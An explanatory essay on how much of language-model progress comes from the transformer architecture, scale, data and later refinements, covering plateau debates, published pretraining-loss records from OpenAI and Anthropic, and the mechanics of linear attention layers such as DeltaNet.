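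Papers that introduce a method also tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. For rotary encoding, a calculation from the original paper gives a gain of 1.7, while Gundlach's team found 1.44 and another group found 1.1 to 1.3.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test every kind of improvement. They used earlier literature to estimate gains of 2x from mixture-of-experts layers, 3x from better data and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x, roughly 1/290 of 22,000x.

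### Extrapolating to the models of 2023

Scale could account for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and a "retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 design, at a range of sizes. The two transformers had similar scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so the smaller improvements since 2017 barely changed how loss falls with compute. The LSTM's exponent was clearly lower, at 0.067. The researchers then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for training compute in 2023.

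| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Chinchilla rebalancing is the 2022 correction that moved compute from larger models to more text. In the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text for 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, with a predicted loss of 2.22. Hoffmann's formula gives 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens for the same compute, with a predicted loss of 2.12. It could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The gain rises with scale because Kaplan's rule makes models grow too fast as compute increases.

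Counting the rebalancing separately understates the transformer's contribution. The 352 figure compares a transformer trained with Kaplan's poor split to an LSTM without that disadvantage. With a good split for both, the transformer's gain is about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could explain the gap. The gap is probably larger, because Ho's 22,000 begins in 2014, while they treat both figures as covering 2012 to 2023. Eleven years at Ho's rate would give about 93,000, or 28 times their total.

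Gundlach and colleagues estimate that small models have improved much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, they estimate that ten years of algorithmic progress might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over the same period.

### Progress compared with what?

When an architecture's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of identical design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly improvement over ordinary ("dense") transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

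With the fitted exponents, the gain over an LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.39, so increasing compute 3.5-fold each year is enough to produce the 63% annual increase in this series without any new invention. A study that measures against an old reference model can therefore report fast algorithmic progress even if developers only trained the same design on a larger scale during that period.

Erdil and Besiroglu found something similar in vision. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months.

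It also becomes harder to divide the credit between architecture and compute. On the fitted curves, going from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs to a modern transformer trained with 10²² lowers the reducible loss from 3.36 to 0.78. If the switch to the transformer comes first, it lowers the loss from 3.36 to 2.80, which is 12% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale. If the increase in compute comes first, the switch lowers the loss from 1.33 to 0.78, which is 37%. Neither order is more correct. Ho and colleagues averaged over such orders to get their 60–95% for scaling, but they also pointed out that the transformer may have made large amounts of compute easier to use, in which case some of the credit for scaling belongs to the architecture.

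Agreement between published rates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one, so they do not confirm each other.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence when it says Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large scales. The team's models all had under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI puts the largest LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The headline figures start from the transformer's compute budget and depend on how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's performance. That is more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the LSTM curve has to extend over eight orders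 of magnitude beyond the data.

Small errors change the result greatly when it is extrapolated this far. The LSTM's and the transformer's exponents differ by 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered this difference by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transition from LSTM to transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain, so the ranking of causes is more secure than the total.

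Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM, which may not have been the best possible version. A two-layer version did worse at every size they tried, but extra layers might help at larger sizes. Training also sent the learning signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers learned from passages of 128 tokens. The team acknowledges that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings could narrow the gap. As a precedent, they mention that researchers long considered plain gradient descent unsuitable for transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the performance gap.

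The short passages probably had the opposite effect. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of 1,024-token passages, so a test on 128-token passages would miss most of that disadvantage.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition. In translation, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids as the amount of data grew. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores instead of loss, had too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

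Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had earlier drawn the same distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), between advances that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scales. They put the transformer in the second group and used translation results from 2017 to estimate its compute gain at 20 to 50 times. The upper figure comes from comparing a single transformer with an ensemble of several ConvS2S models, which needed 52 times as much compute. A single ConvS2S model needed only 6.5 times as much, though it translated somewhat less well.

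They then tested five smaller changes on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Expected to depend on scale? | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (rescaling values within each layer) | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
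| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues see this as support for their distinction, because the last two changes did better in the larger model. But the combined gain from the three changes that should not depend on scale fell by almost half. Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend. The table also lists gains below 1 for multi-query and sparse attention in the larger model, even though both ended with a lower loss than the baseline and so should have gains of at least 1 by the study's own definition. The experiments did not include an LSTM, so they cannot confirm the most important case.

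The transformer's advantage over the LSTM very likely grows with scale over the range that researchers have tested. On the fitted curves, it rises from about 7-fold for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs to about 14-fold at 10¹⁷, the top of that range. Any claim that it reaches a factor of hundreds or thousands at the scale of modern models is still a guess, and researchers are unlikely to test it directly, because they would have to train an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOPs.

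### Did better data matter more?

Gundlach's team did not vary the training data in any of their experiments. Datasets are hard to compare using loss, which measures how well a model predicts a particular collection of text, because a model trained on different text may predict that collection less well and still be more useful. The team allow a factor of 3 for better data, based on a comparison of public datasets in which the newest was up to 10 times as efficient as the older ones. Ho and colleagues also could not separate better data from better use of the same data, so part of what they call algorithmic progress may come from better data rather than from architecture or the training recipe.

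Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's summary of the case, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, known as distillation, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, so distillation saves less for developers training the largest models. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that new architectures and optimizers were starting to matter more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

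Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this experimentally. For each period from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other settings), from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared models trained on different text by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of by loss.

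Over six years, at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so it exaggerates progress here too. Patel and Han note that their joint rate is well below Ho's rate of about 3-fold a year.

This is consistent with the finding that the transformer accounts for most of the gain since 2012, because GPT-2 was already a transformer and the experiment measures only what followed. Over those six years, all the changes to architecture, optimizer and settings together gave less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach's team measured, even on very small models, between an LSTM and a modern transformer. The measures and scales differ, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but both suggest that improvements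 within the transformer paradigm have been modest.

The measured effect of training data depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a large collection from 2020 that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, performed much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which mostly test ordinary English prose, and expect that coding tests would have favored other data. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. For large models, strict filtering can leave too little text to train on.

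Epoch AI concludes that data and scale-dependent changes are both important, but that neither fully explains the measured progress. For example, capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

Efficiency may also be the wrong measure of what architecture contributed after 2017. Patel and Han think work on models was valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible. As models grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. Changes such as rescaling values before each block, sparse attention and FlashAttention reduce these problems, but experiments with 10¹⁹ FLOPs are too small to reach the sizes where they matter most. If an older design can't be trained at a given size, no amount of extra compute lets it match the newer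 one, so the newer design's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

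## Do gains within a paradigm level off?

Changes to the transformer since 2019 have saved only a modest amount of compute, so there may be little left to gain from refining the design. Whether gains have levelled off depends on the measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but scores on tests of ability began to rise faster during that period. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, without any publicly known replacement for the transformer.

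### Three kinds of plateau

A score can stop rising because the test leaves little room for improvement, as ImageNet accuracy did near 90%. The models may still be improving in ways that a harder test would detect.

A power law can also look like a plateau, depending on how the chart is drawn. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). With α = 0.05, that factor is 0.891, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss.

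| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss left | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 8.6 points |
| 10,000 | 63.1% | 7.7 points |

These points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary scale, the first tenfold increase takes up less than a thousandth of the chart's width, and most of the remaining curve looks flat. Still, halving the reducible loss at this exponent takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

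Progress over time then depends on how fast compute budgets grow. If a developer's compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year. If the developer adds only a fixed amount each year, going from one unit to two, three and four, the yearly reduction shrinks from 3.4% to 2.0% and then to 1.4%. The scaling law still holds in this case, but the reductions shrink because compute grows by a smaller factor each year.

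Finally, researchers may run out of ideas, and new methods would then stop adding to the compute-equivalent gain. A chart of released models can't show this by itself, because the models also differ in size and training compute. A new architecture is the most obvious remedy for this kind of plateau, although one with a larger α would also reduce the compute needed for further gains along a power law.

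### Why an S-curve's ceiling is hard to see early

In a popular account of technology, each design follows an S-curve. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling, until a new design begins a curve of its own. The simplest version is logistic growth:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Here y is the level of performance, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. At 5% of the ceiling, the term in brackets is 0.95, so performance grows at 95% of its initial rate. If the ceiling is twice as high, performance has reached 2.5% of it and grows at 97.5% of the initial rate. A forecaster would have to detect that small difference to tell which ceiling is right.

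The table follows both curves from a level of 5. The initial growth rate would double performance every year if there were no ceiling.

| Years later | Level with a ceiling of 100 | Level with a ceiling of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 62.7 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 192.7 |

The gap between the curves is about 7% after two years and 15% after three. By the time the gap is obvious, the lower curve is near its halfway point, where absolute growth is fastest and about to slow.

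Real measurements add noise. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of about 137, with a 90% interval from 133 to 138. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers about four months of progress.

Fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve assumes a ceiling, and a good fit to the early data doesn't confirm that the ceiling exists. Benchmarks also make S-curves look more universal than they are, because any score capped at 100% has to flatten near the top, even if the model's loss is still falling steadily.

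### Do small changes to the transformer still help?

Some of the best evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). The researchers implemented dozens of published modifications in the same codebase, trained the resulting models on the same text, and tested them on tasks such as summarization and answering questions. Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Many of those that did help were minor changes, such as a different nonlinear function, or had originally been developed in that codebase. The researchers suspected that many published gains depended on details of the original implementation.

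That does not mean useful ideas had run out. Mixture-of-experts layers, now common, were among the changes that helped. The team also used one set of training settings for nearly everything, so some modifications might have done better with their own settings, and the models tested were fairly small.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including the plain transformer, mixture-of-experts models and designs without attention, at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture at one size was not always the best at another. The plain transformer scaled best overall, though it was not the best at every compute budget. Researchers who rely on small experiments can therefore choose a design that falls behind at a larger scale, or reject one that would have done well.

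*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the second mistake with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might give a gain of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs but 4 at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale would probably conclude that another tweak had failed.

More recent results are also evidence against a halt in ideas. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one fiftieth of the compute, for about half a million dollars. Magic says it then scaled up tenfold and outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of perplexity. It credits a pretraining recipe that it improved over time, which could include changes to architecture as well as to data and training settings.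 Whatever the mix, the result suggests that large compute-equivalent gains were still available.

Data could become a limit even if methods keep improving. Patel and Han point out that developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so far, and that the supply of human writing on the internet is growing too slowly to replace it. If synthetic text turned out to be a poor substitute, the main source of recent pretraining gains would stall. They did not test this and say they have no particular reason to expect it.

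### The slowdown debate of 2024 and 2025

Reports of a plateau in language models became common in November 2024. *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (The Information, 2024) reported that a model code-named Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* (Reuters, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

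Reports that gains have leveled off could mean that loss stopped falling at the rate the scaling laws predicted, or that it kept falling at that rate but the models didn't become much more useful.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the team that built it, quotes a convention under which each whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number would mean a tenfold increase. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase would remove only 11% of the reducible loss, so the model could have felt disappointing and still matched the scaling curve exactly. The team described predictable test loss as one of the defining features of the GPT series.

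OpenAI's later data support this reading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post about those data on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that GPT-4.5 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Scaling up had lowered the loss, but GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o, a smaller and faster model.

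By then developers had found a cheaper way to improve results. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Much of its training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

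Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Little of this came from better next-word prediction, as OpenAI's o3 shows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 and GPT-4o had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 149 and 127. At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart.

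Progress accelerated on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, but it followed one straight line throughout on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML V2 and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also warns that several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

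Reasoning models did not require a new architecture. Developers could train a transformer much as before, then add a different training objective and use more computation when running the model. If defenders of S-curves call reasoning a paradigm of its own, as many people do in everyday speech, they accept the disputed claim that a field can leave a plateau without replacing the network.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, adds that the speedup happened one company at a time. OpenAI's rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, both changes could come from the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may simply have adopted later. A chart of the best model in the industry hides this, because the company in the lead changes.

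### What OpenAI's loss record shows

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of its base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques for building AI products draw on what a model has learned from predicting a very large body of text. On that view, the quality of the predictions is the best guide to progress. He also proposes that companies use loss to agree on safety limits.

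The test data were code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company could be confident was not in its training data. OpenAI researchers had long relied on it, and *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss." A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

The published measure, log-perplexity, is another name for the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

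In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

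Thirteen models are too few to estimate the two slopes precisely. METR estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The estimate of 7.1 also excludes an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss.

Some of the chart's shape may come from how loss is measured. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the chart does not correct for this. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so a better model could show the same loss per token. That would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later.

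The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern, that newer models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked something similar in open-weight models, using web text, code and a mixture of other material. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI, which keeps its training data private and describes its test set as small.

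The flat stretch is therefore probably real, at least for the models OpenAI chose to release. Pretraining methods may still have improved during that time. A company that finds a way to reach the same loss with a smaller model can release that model and cut its prices, and this chart would show no progress.

### Why did loss start to fall faster?

The break is surprising because a scaling law predicts the opposite. If compute and efficiency keep growing at their usual rates, the reducible loss shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so the absolute drop should get smaller each year.

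If α is 0.05 and the reducible loss is 1, a fall of 0.022 takes roughly 1.6 times the effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A fall of 0.156 takes about 30 times. The true values of both for OpenAI's models could change these numbers a lot, but on any plausible values effective compute must have started growing much faster, and the explanations differ over why.

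One possible explanation is AI-assisted research, since AI systems could help researchers write code, run experiments and search for better data. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data were the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and keeping whatever works best. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that better methods take three to six months to show up in pretraining. To explain a break in February 2026, AI assistance would already have had to make a large difference between August and November 2025. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing, which places the largest effect after the break.

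gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic explanation, which combines a backlog of human ideas with delayed scaling. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once the company had solved its scaling problems, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and also use computing capacity that earlier models had left idle. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

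The delay in scaling and the backlog of ideas would have different effects on efficiency. More compute moves a model further along an existing scaling curve, while better methods lower the curve. The two effects look identical on OpenAI's chart because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs, which would separate them.

If the backlog explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow after the company has run out of ideas saved over two years and caught up on scaling, which it can do only once. If AI assistance is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly, perhaps even faster as the assistants improve. The lower loss of OpenAI's internal model fits both explanations, because a staged increase in scale could easily include one more step.

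### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, provides a second record, this one of Anthropic's pretraining losses over time. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

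This favors gw's account for much of OpenAI's break. A general limit of the transformer, or of pretraining, should have held back both companies, but Anthropic's loss fell steadily, which suggests that the flat stretch came from OpenAI's own difficulties and choices. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster too. AI assistance could have helped both companies, but so could a shared increase in computing capacity. The companies also used different test data, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

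### Why capability scores did not jump

ECI and METR's own capability index, MCI, show no change of trend at the time that corresponds to the sharp break in loss. If loss measures progress, the break should also appear in tests of ability like these.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note on December 5. Their hypothesis, as Techkoll summarizes it, is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Both indices let models use as many tokens as are useful, so better reasoning can raise the scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on each ability. An index could therefore rise steadily if reasoning supplied most of the gains in 2025 and pretraining supplied more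 of them in 2026.

GPT-4o and o3 fit the first half of this account. Anthropic's experience also fits, since Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. The second half is harder to check because nobody has published how the gains of 2026 divide between the two.

Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 suggests that roughly half of the progress in open-weight models came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not hold for the leading closed models.

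dprkay suspects that the indices themselves tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. Such an index could smooth over a real acceleration or a plateau, so its steady rise from 2024 to 2026 doesn't prove that nothing leveled off.

### Was a new architecture responsible?

Public information does not establish that a change in architecture made the loss fall faster. The explanations above are compute, data, accumulated research and AI assistance, and either of the last two could include changes to the network. For example, OpenAI might have improved its attention layers or its mixture-of-experts design and reported only the resulting loss.

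The lack of such an announcement is weak evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to keep a better design secret. When METR assessed AI-assisted research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

A plot of loss against compute would narrow the possibilities. If the 2026 models lay on the old curve, extra compute would explain the fall in loss. If they lay on a lower, parallel curve, better methods would have reduced the compute needed by a constant factor, as most changes within the transformer have. A steeper curve would be the most interesting result, since the switch from LSTMs to transformers appears to have changed the exponent and few later changes have. But even a steeper curve would not identify the cause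 with certainty, because the Chinchilla correction also produced a gain that grew with scale, without changing the architecture. Only the companies that own the new networks can run the side-by-side tests that would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe.

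## Is the transformer being replaced?

Many developers of open-weight language models now replace most of the transformer's attention layers with layers that need less computation. None of the leading open models has dropped attention entirely, so this is still a modification of the transformer rather than a paradigm shift. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so nearly all the evidence comes from open ones. People who expect a real successor often want a model that keeps learning after its training ends, which the replacement layers don't provide.

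### What attention costs on long texts

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, the key-value cache, grows with every token. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, in which each key and each value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each token then adds

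80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where one factor of 2 covers the key and the value, and the other the bytes per number. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 43 GB, and a million tokens need 328 GB. The model reads the whole cache for every token it writes, so it slows down as the text gets longer. Reading a long prompt is expensive too, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length.

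A linear attention layer instead keeps a fixed-size matrix for each head. With 64 heads per layer and 128×128 matrices, the same 80 layers would need about 0.17 GB for text of any length. The ordinary cache is smaller only for texts shorter than 512 tokens.

### How linear attention works

Without the softmax function, an attention layer's output for token t would be the sum of (q_t · k_j)v_j over all tokens j up to t, where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. The same query appears in every term, so the layer can add up the rest in advance and multiply by the query at the end. The running total is a matrix S:

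S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

and the output is S_t q_t. The product v_t k_tᵀ multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a 128×128 grid. The layer adds this grid to the matrix and can then forget the token. Its work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of with the square.

Like an LSTM, this layer carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. But a single head's memory holds 16,384 numbers, and the layer can still be trained in parallel because its keys and values, unlike an LSTM's gates, don't depend on its previous output.

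In the simple version, entries interfere with each other. Suppose the values are single numbers and the keys have two components. The layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory is now (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4), and reading it with the first key gives 6 instead of 3. Interference disappears only when the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys.

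The delta rule reduces the damage by writing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Here β_t, usually between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the memory returns 1.8 for the second key before the update, so with β = 1 the layer writes only the missing 3.2.

| Update rule | Reading with the first key (stored value 3) | Reading with the second key (stored value 5) |
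|---|---|---|
| Simple linear attention | 6 | 6.8 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 4.92 | 5 |

The newest entry is now exact, but the older one is still wrong. If both entries had used the same key, the delta rule would have replaced 3 with 5, while simple linear attention would have returned 8.

The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. The squared error ½‖Sk − v‖² has the gradient (Sk − v)kᵀ with respect to S, so a step of size β against this gradient gives the update above. The memory is in effect a very small network that is trained while the model processes its input, although the model's ordinary weights don't change.

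Gating lets the layer forget by multiplying the old memory by a factor between 0 and 1 before each update, much as an LSTM's forget gate does. Mamba, the best-known family of state-space models, came from the equations that describe how physical systems change over time, but its second version has an update of nearly the same form as linear attention with a gate. In the table, S is the old memory, α is a single forgetting factor and D is a diagonal matrix that holds a separate factor for each entry of the key.

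| Layer | New memory |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ |
| Mamba-2 (simplified) | αS + vkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | SD + β(v − SDk)kᵀ |

Kimi Delta Attention can keep some features for a long time while quickly forgetting others. If it forgets all features at the same rate, it becomes Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The finer control seems to help. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). Researchers are still finding new variants, some with the help of AI agents (Liu, An and colleagues, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

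### Exact recall and the limits of faster methods

No update rule can make a fixed-size memory hold an unlimited amount of text. If a prompt lists 10,000 names and phone numbers, an attention layer can match a name against the stored keys and copy the number beside it. A linear attention layer has to store all the entries in the same few matrices before it processes the user's request for one of them. Average loss can hide this weakness, because most tokens in ordinary text don't require exact recall. *Zoology*, a study cited by Tan and colleagues, found that models with similar overall loss could differ substantially in recall.

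Subquadratic alternatives also face a theoretical limit. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Alman and Yu proved that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents, and that no algorithm can do so in truly subquadratic time if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. Any truly subquadratic model would therefore fail on some collections, whether it uses Mamba layers or a design not yet invented.

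*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* also cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that attention must take quadratic time, again assuming a conjecture. The essay treats this as a limit on the transformer. Alman and Yu's result instead limits the transformer's faster alternatives, since it means that they give up some ability for speed. Neither proof shows how often ordinary tasks need that ability. The proofs also don't rule out mixing the two kinds of layer, because a model with even a few full attention layers still takes quadratic time.

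### Two verdicts on the same day

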